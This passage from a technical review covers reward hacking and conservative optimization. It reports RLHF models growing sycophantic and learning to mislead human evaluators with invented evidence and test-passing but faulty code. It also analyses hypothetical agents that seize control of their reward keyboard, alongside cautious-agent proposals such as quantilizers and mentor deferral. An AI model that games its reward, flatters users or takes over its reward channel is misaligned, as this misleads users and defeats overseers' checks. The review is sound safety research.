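Passaro and colleagues compared these versions with RAM, a fast fine-tuning method that uses only the usual penalty. They tried several penalty strengths for RAM and evaluated each run when it first reached a given reward. This avoids comparing a run that has barely improved with one that has improved much more. The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a reward of 0.96, averaged over three runs. Drift is the Fréchet distance between the models' images, using 64 images from each model per prompt.

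| Method | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | OCR: drift | OCR: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Usual penalty, best strength | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With distance bonus | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet bonus | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim bonus | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The bonuses reduced drift, increased diversity or did both. Strengthening the usual penalty could not match this on GenEval, because no stronger setting reached 0.96 in all three runs. The bonuses made each training step only 3 to 9 percent longer. The DreamSim version gained the most diversity, as expected, since it trains on a closely related measure. The distance bonus also helped, even though it does not train on any of the feature encoders used in the tests.

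The bonuses preserve more diversity than the usual penalty, but the gain is still much smaller than the loss from fine-tuning. On GenEval, the usual penalty kept 58 percent of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with 65 percent for the distance bonus and 75 percent for the DreamSim bonus.

The same paper gives some evidence that a moving reference allows more drift. DiffusionNFT and another method, AWM, mainly penalize distance from a recent copy of the model. At a GenEval reward of about 0.95, drift was 144 for DiffusionNFT and 159 for AWM, compared with 113 for RAM with a suitable penalty tied to the original model. The moving reference may not be the main cause of this difference, because the methods differ in other ways and the DiffusionNFT and AWM figures come from single training runs.

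Passaro and colleagues use drift and lost diversity to measure reward hacking. Neither is exploitation in the sense used here, since a model can drift because its images are getting better, and one that stays close to the original can still produce images that the scorer overrates. The new method scored about the same as RAM on ImageReward and a similar model, PickScore, so the bonuses preserved more of the original distribution at about the same reward. The tests don't show that the images were better. The bonuses that pull towards the pretrained model also preserve its biases.

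## Errors within the range of the training data

The methods described so far guard against a scorer's errors on candidates unlike its training data. They do little about errors on candidates similar to that data, such as a reward model overrating long replies because its raters preferred them.

### The regret bound with biased labels

Suppose each label equals the true objective plus a systematic bias, f(x) + b(x). The scorer f̂ learns to predict the labels, so the uncertainty estimate u(x) bounds only the error in learning them:

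|f̂(x) − (f(x) + b(x))| ≤ u(x).

The proof for lower confidence bounds still works with f + b in place of f. For the chosen candidate x̂ and the truly best candidate x*, it gives

f(x̂) + b(x̂) ≥ f(x*) + b(x*) − 2u(x*).

Rearranging this shows that the regret, f(x*) − f(x̂), is at most 2u(x*) + b(x̂) − b(x*).

With unlimited data, u can fall to zero, but the bias term b remains. If the labels overrate every candidate by the same amount, b does not affect which candidate the search picks. Otherwise, the search favours candidates with a large b.

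In the example at the start of the report, 100 of the 1,000 familiar candidates got an undeserved bonus of 2 points. The bias term allows a regret of up to 2, and the actual regret was about 0.7. An uncertainty penalty would not have helped, because the scorer's uncertainty was no higher for those 100 candidates than for the others.

Making u large enough to cover b as well would restore the original guarantee, but the data provide no way to estimate b. Scorers trained on the same labels will share the bias b, and held-out labels contain it too. Lambert lists several sources of error in reward models, including failure to fit the preferences and overfitting to them. Lambert also asks how well paid raters' judgments match what users want. Fitting those judgments better would not correct any mismatch.

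### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this problem for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The paper assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data, so only the raters' bias matters. Under the standard model of pairwise preferences, the difference between two replies' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it, the agreeing reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

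Optimization then magnifies the difference. Suppose the starting model agrees with the mistake 10 percent of the time. KL regularization with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, which raises the rate of agreement to 86 percent. The KL divergence is only 1.6 nats, less than for best-of-16. The error doesn't have to be large or heavy-tailed to have this effect, and replies that agree and replies that don't were both common from the start.

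A stronger penalty slows this growth, and with β = 1 agreement rises only to 14 percent. But the penalty would limit the effect of an equally large real difference in quality just as much, so it reduces improvement along with exploitation.

The bias does not always arise when most raters favour agreement. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent do in the tenth. The mean log odds of preferring agreement are then about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction on average.

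Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

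These tests alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the labels or in how the reward models generalized. But Shapira and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human preference data, which found that raters are more likely to choose replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

### Biases in recent reward models

Better reward models are still biased toward the user's answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and one older one. They kept only the questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The recent models switched to the user's answer in 24 to 58 percent of cases, and the older one in 63 percent. Inability to identify the right answer doesn't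 explain these errors.

Length bias has changed more. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer replies are over-represented among those that raters choose, so reward models learn to give longer replies higher scores. Fein and colleagues tested how often reward models scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above wrong ones. The correct answers averaged 171 words in one version and 477 in a wordier one. The older reward model favored the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer ones favored it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

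The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If a reward model learns from people's mistakes, training against it might produce replies that exploit the same mistakes in people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, Llama-2-7B answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another used one trained on general chatbot preferences. In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues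 chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table shows how their judgments changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
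|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct after training, but people approved them more often. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set.

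The programming task matches the derivation closely. A computer can run the two tests exactly, so there is no learning error, u is zero, and an uncertainty penalty would subtract nothing. All of the error comes from bias in the reward, which gives full marks to programs that pass the simple tests and fail the others.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the evidence from the story task. They found that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. As a result, the language model could learn only to make its answers sound right.

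They repeated the version with general preferences, using Llama 3.1, full stories and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When they again hid the stories from the reward model and shortened them for the language model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or the prompt.

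Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain models on the other two rewards. They found a smaller fault in the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that hiding the story from the reward model imitates evaluators who have no time to check a long text.

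The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads people, but the original experiment is still a good example of bias that more data cannot remove. A reward model that never sees the story has to give a true argument and an equally polished false one about the same score, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

### An experiment in which caution seemed to backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can increase exploitation. They first used DPO to train three versions of Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of preferences, each with a different value of β. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true objective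 was the share of correct answers.

To measure damage, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their values at the start of the second stage, then subtracted the accuracy from the reward. They added up this gap over the whole run, counting negative gaps as zero.

| β | Damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

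The most conservative model suffered the most damage, although its replies were slightly closer to the reward models' training data (a distance of 0.163, compared with 0.175 for the least conservative model). Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. They argue that a high β confines the model to a narrow range of replies on which the reward models happen to disagree, and that reinforcement learning then exploits the disagreement.

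The paper's own measurements give this explanation little support. *Entropy*, which measures how varied a model's word choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three models. During reinforcement learning, it rose slightly for the most conservative model and fell slightly for the least conservative one. The paper also claims to prove that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. In theory, a very high β returns the starting model, with all of its diversity.

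The measure of damage is also unreliable. The gap was negative for most of training, which under the paper's definition means accuracy had grown by a larger factor than the reward. In the least conservative run, it reached about −3 million, probably because the first measured accuracy was zero, which makes the formula divide by a tiny constant. Counting such values as zero damage could make that run look safer than it was.

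The rank correlation of 1.0 between β and damage is weak evidence because there are only three settings. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05, which an exact test on three points cannot produce, and it reports no repeated runs. The strength of the penalty during reinforcement learning also depended on β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conservatism in the first stage.

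The paper also recommends keeping β below about 1.08, based on a curve with three adjustable constants fitted to the three results. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such a curve fits perfectly by construction.

Part of the finding is still plausible. They measured each reply's distance from the average of the training examples' features, and the reward models can badly overrate a reply that is close to that average. Those models learned general preferences between replies, which may favour a clear, well-organized solution even when its answer is wrong.

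### Better labels as a separate remedy

Conservative methods are meant only to control errors from extrapolation. In the derivation, pessimism still limits the part of the regret due to learning error to 2u(x*). The rest comes from the labels, and reducing it requires better labels or a correction for a known bias.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of better labels by training the same models with rewards based on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people much less often than those trained on the original rewards. This remedy requires answers that someone can check, and most chatbot requests have no answer key.

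Corrections work for some biases. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal features that distinguishes wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the magnitude of the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

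Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of replies that agree with a mistaken user. They derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from becoming more common, which is 0.41 in the example above. Applying the penalty requires detecting such agreement during training, and they warn that optimization may exploit the detector's errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that correcting one bias can redirect the search to other biases. Correcting for length, for instance, may increase sycophancy or expressions of confidence.

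Conservatism can still limit the harm from uncorrected biases. The bound √(C·ε²) on the average error after selection applies to errors of any origin, if ε measures the scorer's error against the true objective. If the designer estimates ε from held-out labels with the same bias, the estimate will miss the bias and the bound will be too low. A reliable estimate requires at least a small set of more careful labels, such as answers that experts have checked without a time limit.

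## Proposals to keep an agent's plans near familiar cases

Some researchers propose applying the same caution to AI agents that plan their own actions. Here the candidate is a plan, the scorer is the agent's learned concept of what people want, and a bad choice may do irreversible harm. The proposals consist mostly of informal arguments and theorems about idealized agents, with little experimental evidence.

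### Learning a narrow concept

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* sets out a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The agent should learn a concept that is simple but also accepts as few things as possible. Suppose someone tells the agent that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these examples.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | No limit |
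| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

If the agent learns the first rule and then looks for the largest member, it will end up far from any example. The last rule is safe but never lets the agent find anything new. Yudkowsky wants something like the two in between.

His main example is an agent that has seen five burritos and five other objects and has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may allow poison, since none of the ten objects was a poisoned burrito. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example might not teach the agent to avoid ricin. A narrow rule could exclude both, because none of the five good burritos contained either toxin. The rule has to describe the burrito itself, not its image, since a poisoned burrito can look just like a safe one.

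Yudkowsky would apply conservatism to methods as well as results. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building it with molecular machines. If an unusual step had large advantages, the agent could flag it for a person to check.

The proposal includes no algorithm or proof. One commenter suggests using an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. But all four rules classify the seven numbers correctly, so a penalty for errors on the examples can't distinguish between them, and a preference for simplicity would then favour "all odd numbers".

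Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, suggests that the agent instead consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito. If the first three rules in the table have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, then the number 7 certainly belongs to the set, while 1,001 has only a 50 percent chance of belonging. Yudkowsky replies that the most likely burrito may still be strange. For instance, if the bad examples were stale, the agent might make a burrito far fresher than any example.

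Christiano also argues that a good enough judge of burritos would make special work on narrow concepts unnecessary, because the agent would learn to avoid doubtful cases to earn its reward. If the judge checked 1 percent of burritos, it could use 50 times as much computation on each as the agent did. Yudkowsky worries that the agent might seize control of the reward or use a poison the judge's builders didn't know about.

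### Which data make a plan familiar

The agent may have learned its world model from millions of documents, but the concept of a good burrito from ten objects. Which of these datasets defines the support?

A cautious agent needs its plans to be supported by both the world model's data and the labelled examples, because the two bear on different errors. The world model's data determine how well the agent can predict what a plan will do, and the labelled examples help determine whether it knows that people would want the result. The world model's data may cover a burrito with botulinum toxin well, so the agent can correctly predict that it will kill someone, but the burrito is unlike any approved example. If the agent plans to make an ordinary burrito with molecular machines, the problem may instead be that it has little basis for predicting what the machines will make.

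The larger dataset can also help with the second question. If the agent has learned that people avoid poison, it may not need a labelled example of each one. But it first has to work out that the labels refer to what people want rather than whatever makes them approve. Both concepts may fit every example, and they differ only on plans that deceive the people giving the labels. A useful test of a plan's familiarity is therefore whether every concept that still fits the data gives the plan the same label.

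Stuart Armstrong's *concept extrapolation*, the subject of episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), instead aims to extend concepts sensibly to new situations, for example by deciding whether a novel combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

### Acting on the worst plausible world model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that is cautious when its hypotheses disagree. It can hand any decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

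1. It updates the probabilities of its world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards.
2. It keeps the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β.
3. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the plan's lowest value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every plan's lowest value is zero.

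Suppose operators reward the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. The agent assigns 90 percent probability to a model that predicts reward from the keys pressed, and 9 percent to one that predicts it from the operators' satisfaction. Doing the assigned task is worth 0.8 in both models. Taking over the keyboard is worth 1.0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An agent that averaged the two would take over the keyboard, for an expected value of about 0.92. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers both models and does the task. With β at 0.8, it considers only the first and takes over the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter offer a similar example as an informal argument.

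Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened. If the event isn't too hard to compute, the agent will never be the first to cause it, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world model. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is this model's initial probability divided by w. Until the event happens, both models fit the data equally well, so their ratio stays at c. If β is high enough to keep the second model under consideration, any action that immediately causes the event has a lowest value of zero. The agent then picks something else or defers. The designer never has to describe the event.

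The theorem may require a β very close to 1. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee needs a β within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. If a long period of mentor control first raises the true model's probability to nearly 1, a β of 0.99999 is enough.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy. The agent is practical to compute only when its set of models is very simple.

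Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that guarantees of this kind compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already ruined everything can still count as successful. Cohen and Hutter rely on their separate safety theorem to prevent this. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state and compare their total rewards.

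In one proposal, the agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen. The proposal assumes a measure of distance between situations, with knowledge carrying over less reliably as distance grows. Under standard learning assumptions, average regret and the rate of asking both provably approach zero, even when mistakes are irreversible. But in n dimensions, the bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten.

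### Matching the search to the scorer's error

The optimizer's curse gives another reason to stay near familiar plans. Models that fit the same data tend to disagree most about unfamiliar plans, so a Bayesian correction for the curse changes those plans' scores the most. If the agent had the same prior expectation for every plan and were equally uncertain about each, the correction would not change their ranking.

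This argument depends on what the agent expects from unfamiliar plans. In the example at the start of the report, the correction kept a tenth of the best unfamiliar candidate's lead over its group's mean of −2. If the agent had expected that group to average 3, the correction would have reduced the candidate's score from 8.2 to about 3.5, still higher than the best familiar candidate's 3.2. Low expectations seem reasonable for plans, since most arbitrary plans achieve nothing useful, but the agent has to get them from prior knowledge.

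In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes setting a quantilizer's q, the share of top-ranked plans it draws from, using a bound on the scorer's average error. The designer can estimate that error with held-out examples. The agent then chooses the distribution over plans with the best guaranteed average value, given that bound.

Suppose ordinary plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their average error is at most ε. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and its average error is at most ε/q. The guaranteed value is therefore

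1 − q/2 − ε/q,

which is highest at q = √(2ε). If ε is 0.005, the agent should choose from the top 10 percent, for a guaranteed average of 0.9. A loose bound makes it more cautious. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of 16 percent for an image classifier whose true error was about 1.8 percent. If the bound in the example were nine times too high, the agent would choose from the top 30 percent and could guarantee only 0.7.

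This simpler calculation follows earlier work by Jessica Taylor. Gillen's version gives each plan a distribution of possible values and bounds how poorly those distributions predict the true values. In his toy examples, the best policy was often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excluded the highest-scoring plans because their values were too uncertain.

The bound holds only if the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the reference plans. Gillen acknowledges that it gives little information about situations that never occur in that distribution. He also warns that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes without restraint. One commenter replies that some quantilizing agents would avoid this, citing then-unpublished work.

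### New plans made from familiar parts

A test that compares whole plans with past ones could reject nearly every plan. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes notes that even putting on a sock is new in this sense, because nobody has ever put on that particular sock in that place with that song in their head. He argues that a brain-like agent would estimate a plan's value by combining learned predictions for its familiar parts.

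The designer could then make the agent cautious by letting any part of a plan veto it if that part's predicted value is too low. If a plan's parts have predicted values of 5, 4 and −3, their average is 2, but the lowest is −3, so a cautious agent rejects the plan. Byrnes doesn't know where to set the threshold. If the veto is too sensitive, the agent does nothing, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses real problems. Doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance halfway through surgery.

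The veto also misses harm that comes from combining familiar actions. Cleaning with bleach and cleaning with ammonia are both familiar, but mixing the two produces toxic gas. The agent has to check how the actions interact, which again requires predicting something new.

### Harmful plans that look ordinary

As with the earlier methods, a strong search may find a harmful plan that looks normal in the chosen features. Yudkowsky himself warns about this on Arbital, and suggests treating a plan as exceptional if it is the only conservative option with some special property that the search selects for. But every plan might then look exceptional simply because the agent chose it.

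In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find a related weakness in KL penalties that keep an agent close to a model of a trusted person. A Bayesian model can't be certain that the person would never take a particular action, so it gives some probability even to actions the person would never take, and the agent can exploit this.

Suppose two equally likely models of the person give these probabilities.

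| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

A policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of only 3 nats from the average, which a large enough reward would outweigh. Cohen and colleagues recommend a pessimistic imitator, which in this example would use the lowest probabilities and so forbid C. The remaining probabilities add up to 90 percent, and the missing 10 percent means the agent sometimes refuses to act and needs help. They acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight may be a serious drawback.

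### Many ordinary steps

A sequence of actions can be very unusual as a whole even if each action is ordinary. If an agent quantilizes each of 100 steps separately with q = 1/2, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Quantilizing whole sequences with the same q limits the rise to a factor of two.

Gillen proposes choosing each action in light of the earlier ones, so that the full sequence follows the intended distribution. In a comment on the proposal, Charlie Steiner doubts that an agent could usually do this exactly. Gillen hopes that approximations would work, or that the agent could correct them by rejecting some samples, but has not proved either.

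A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests checking behaviour at several scales, for example by asking whether a text's individual words and its summary both look normal. Cohen and Hutter's theorem can also cover gradual harm, because an event may depend on the whole history. The agent's models must still be able to compute the event.

### Losing to less cautious agents

Caution may disadvantage an agent against competitors and tempt its owners to loosen the limits. A commenter on Gillen's proposal warns that each small increase in optimization may seem harmless until the agent has crossed a dangerous threshold. Gillen thinks a value of q derived from measured error would be harder to ignore than an arbitrary one. He wants to use such agents for limited tasks, including research on more lasting safety methods.

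Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a cautious agent could still outperform people. Their agent can use any pattern that its plausible models agree on, and they think people often miss patterns that are 99 percent certain to be real. But an agent that outperforms its human mentor may still fall behind an unrestricted AI. Addressing the commenter's concern therefore also requires developers to agree on how much optimization to allow.

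### Harmful human precedents

People sometimes do terrible things, so a reference distribution of human actions includes some of them. If one human plan in 10,000 involves fraud, and fraud always gets the highest scores, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent commits fraud 1 percent of the time. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a conservative agent told to produce smiling faces might give people heroin, because heroin is an existing drug.

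Cohen and Hutter's theorem protects only against events that have never happened, so once a mentor has caused a disaster, the agent may cause another. They suggest choosing a mentor whom people trust not to cause a disaster. Avoiding disaster is much easier than recognizing every dangerous plan, since some of those plans may be too complicated for a person to stumble into. Designers could also remove harmful examples from the reference data, but they would have to recognize the harm first.

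## Choosing the strength of the constraint and measuring its cost

Every conservative method has a setting that balances improvement against the risk of exploiting the scorer's errors, such as the weight on an uncertainty penalty, the strength β of a KL penalty or a quantilizer's fraction q. The designer usually has to choose this setting without knowing the true value of anything the search will find. The scorer's predictions can't guide the choice, because loosening the constraint almost always raises the predicted value of the selected candidate, whether or not its true value rises.

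The simplest solution is to use the same value for every task. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, for example, gives one set of values for its method's three settings across all five design tasks. This works if the scorer's errors grow at a similar rate in each task, which the designer can't check from the setting alone.

### Holding out the best data

A designer can imitate the real task by setting aside the best fifth of the dataset and training the scorer on the rest. The held-out designs are better than any in the training data, and the designer already knows their true values. The designer repeats this with several settings of the constraint and keeps the one that does best on the held-out designs.

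The result depends on how the designer defines "best". In *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, Beckham and Piché (2022) test which measures track the true objective on tasks where it is available. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) compares squared error on out-of-distribution designs with a measure of how well the scorer ranks them. The ranking measure's correlation with the quality of the final designs was higher by an average of 0.364. On two tasks, Superconductor and TF Bind 8, lower squared error went with worse final designs.

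Even a good measure can only use designs that someone has already tested, so it would give no information about the unfamiliar group B in the earlier two-group example.

### Confidence intervals for a search's designs

*Conformal prediction* uses a scorer's errors on held-out examples to put an interval around a new prediction. If 90 percent of those errors are smaller than 0.5, the prediction plus or minus 0.5 should contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. This assumes that the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, which is false for a design chosen by search.

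*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) corrects for the difference by weighting each held-out example by w(x), its probability under the search divided by its probability under the data. Fannjiang and Listgarten used the same weights when retraining a scorer. The new design also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as possibly infinite. It then takes the 90th percentile of the weighted errors.

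The weights of 1,000 held-out examples add up to about 1,000. If the new design's weight exceeds about 111, it makes up more than a tenth of the combined total and the interval becomes infinite, meaning the data can't support any limit on the error. With 10,000 held-out examples, this happens above a weight of about 1,111.

When data are too scarce to set any aside, a slower version of the method retrains the scorer once for each example, leaving that example out. If the designer knows both distributions, the resulting intervals contain the measured value at least 90 percent of the time, for any scorer and any amount of data.

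Fannjiang and colleagues tested this version on 8,192 fluorescent proteins with measured brightness in red and blue. They trained scorers on 96 to 384 proteins and sampled new ones from the reward tilt with λ = 1/β, so a higher λ means a weaker constraint. Predicted brightness rose with λ for both colours. They also measured how often the whole predicted interval for a new protein's brightness lay above the true brightness of one of the original proteins. For blue, this happened more often as λ rose to 6, the highest value tested, but for red it happened less often above λ = 2. A single λ for both colours would therefore have been too loose for red or too tight for blue, even though the proteins were the same.

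Another test involved the protein shells of viruses that carry genes into cells. The intervals hardly widened between λ = 1 and λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17 percent were infinite. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a λ of 4 or 5. But the designs' average true quality was still higher at λ = 7, so a designer who followed this advice would have missed some improvement.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many designs. About one interval in ten may miss the true value, and a designer who picks the design with the highest lower bound will tend to pick one whose interval misses it.

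### Testing the setting directly

A designer choosing a setting doesn't need an interval for each design. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, test whether a setting's designs will meet a target as a group, such as a minimum average value. Their estimate of the average true value is, in essence,

average prediction for the designs + average of w(x)(y − f̂(x)) over held-out examples.

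If the predictions average 2.0 and the weighted errors average −0.8, the estimate is 1.2. The method accepts a setting only if its estimate exceeds the target by more than chance would likely explain. Trying more settings makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so each must pass a stricter test. With 101 settings and a 10 percent limit on the risk of accepting any bad one, each must pass at about the 0.1 percent level.

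They tried 101 values of β between 0.2 and 0.7 on GB1, a protein for which researchers have measured every variant at four positions. The targets were average values between 0 and 1.5, where the natural protein scores 0 and the training data averaged −4.8. For most targets, choosing by predictions alone accepted at least one value of β that missed the target in every trial. The corrected method did so in fewer than 10 percent of trials for every target. For many targets it accepted at least one value in every trial, though it did so less often for targets above 1.

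A version based on conformal prediction accepted no setting in any experiment. As with lower confidence bounds, an overly strict guarantee can rule out useful choices.

The corrected method still needs held-out data that resemble the designs, because the weighting reduces the effective amount of data. The designer must also know or estimate the weights. In a test on RNA design with estimated weights, the error rate rose above the intended 10 percent but stayed far below the rate from using predictions alone.

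### Using a few real measurements

Measuring some of the search's own designs avoids the need for weights, but a designer who can measure only a few will detect only large differences between settings. Suppose the designer tests ten designs at each of five settings, and the true values at each setting have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two settings' averages then has a standard error of 0.45, so the designer could easily miss a real difference of 0.5.

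Choosing the highest of the five averages also brings back the optimizer's curse. If all five settings are equally good, the highest average overstates its setting's true average by about 0.37. The designer needs fresh tests to measure how good the chosen setting is.

Published results, such as those for BRAID and NEUBAY, often depend on tuning with real measurements. A fair comparison counts these measurements among the resources the method uses.

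### Measuring exploitation and lost improvement

On a benchmark, researchers can measure the true value of the final candidates at each constraint strength and plot the results. Each strength should get the same number of search steps and final candidates. Otherwise, a loose constraint may look safe only because the search stopped early.

In the two-group example, subtracting less than 1.7 standard deviations gives a true value of −1.0, and subtracting more gives 3.2. This increase is the exploitation prevented. If group B's true values average 3 instead of −2, subtracting less than 3.4 standard deviations gives a true value of 4.0, and subtracting more gives 3.2. This decrease is the improvement lost. A single score at a single setting can't show both effects.

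The plot should include the typical design as well as the best of many. Suppose 2 percent of method A's designs have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0, while every design from method B has a value of 0.9. The table gives the average value of the best design found.

| Designs tested | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 128 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Method A ranks first under the usual best-of-128 rule even though 98 percent of its designs fail. That ranking suits a laboratory that can test 128 designs at once, but a company that can build only one robot should choose B.

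### Faults in the benchmarks

Some benchmarks use a second learned model in place of the true objective, as Design-Bench does for superconductors. Beckham and Piché warn that such a stand-in is vulnerable to adversarial examples. If the scorer and the stand-in are trained on similar data, they may overrate the same designs, and the benchmark will then count exploitation of the scorer's errors as improvement. A conservative method's constraint may then look unnecessarily strict because it excludes designs that only seem good.

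Differences in score between methods are often small. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, seven methods score between 0.942 and 0.967 on the D'Kitty robot task. The paper's own method has a mean rank of 1.6 across five tasks, compared with 2.6 for the method from *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*. But their average scores are 0.816 and 0.812, and on every task the gap between them is smaller than the older method's reported variation.

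Results for the same method also vary between papers. ROOT scores 0.685 on TF Bind 10 in the paper that introduced it and 0.652 in this comparison. That difference is three times the gap between the two best methods on the task. These benchmarks can reveal a collapse like plain ascent's on Ant Morphology, but they provide little evidence about which of the leading methods is better.

### Where the scorer has to be accurate

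Adding 10 to every prediction makes a scorer much less accurate but doesn't change which design scores highest. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* therefore studies ranking error, the probability that the scorer ranks a nearly optimal design below a worse one. It proves an upper bound on this error that grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the training data. In a test on a function of two variables, ranking error also rose with distance from the data.

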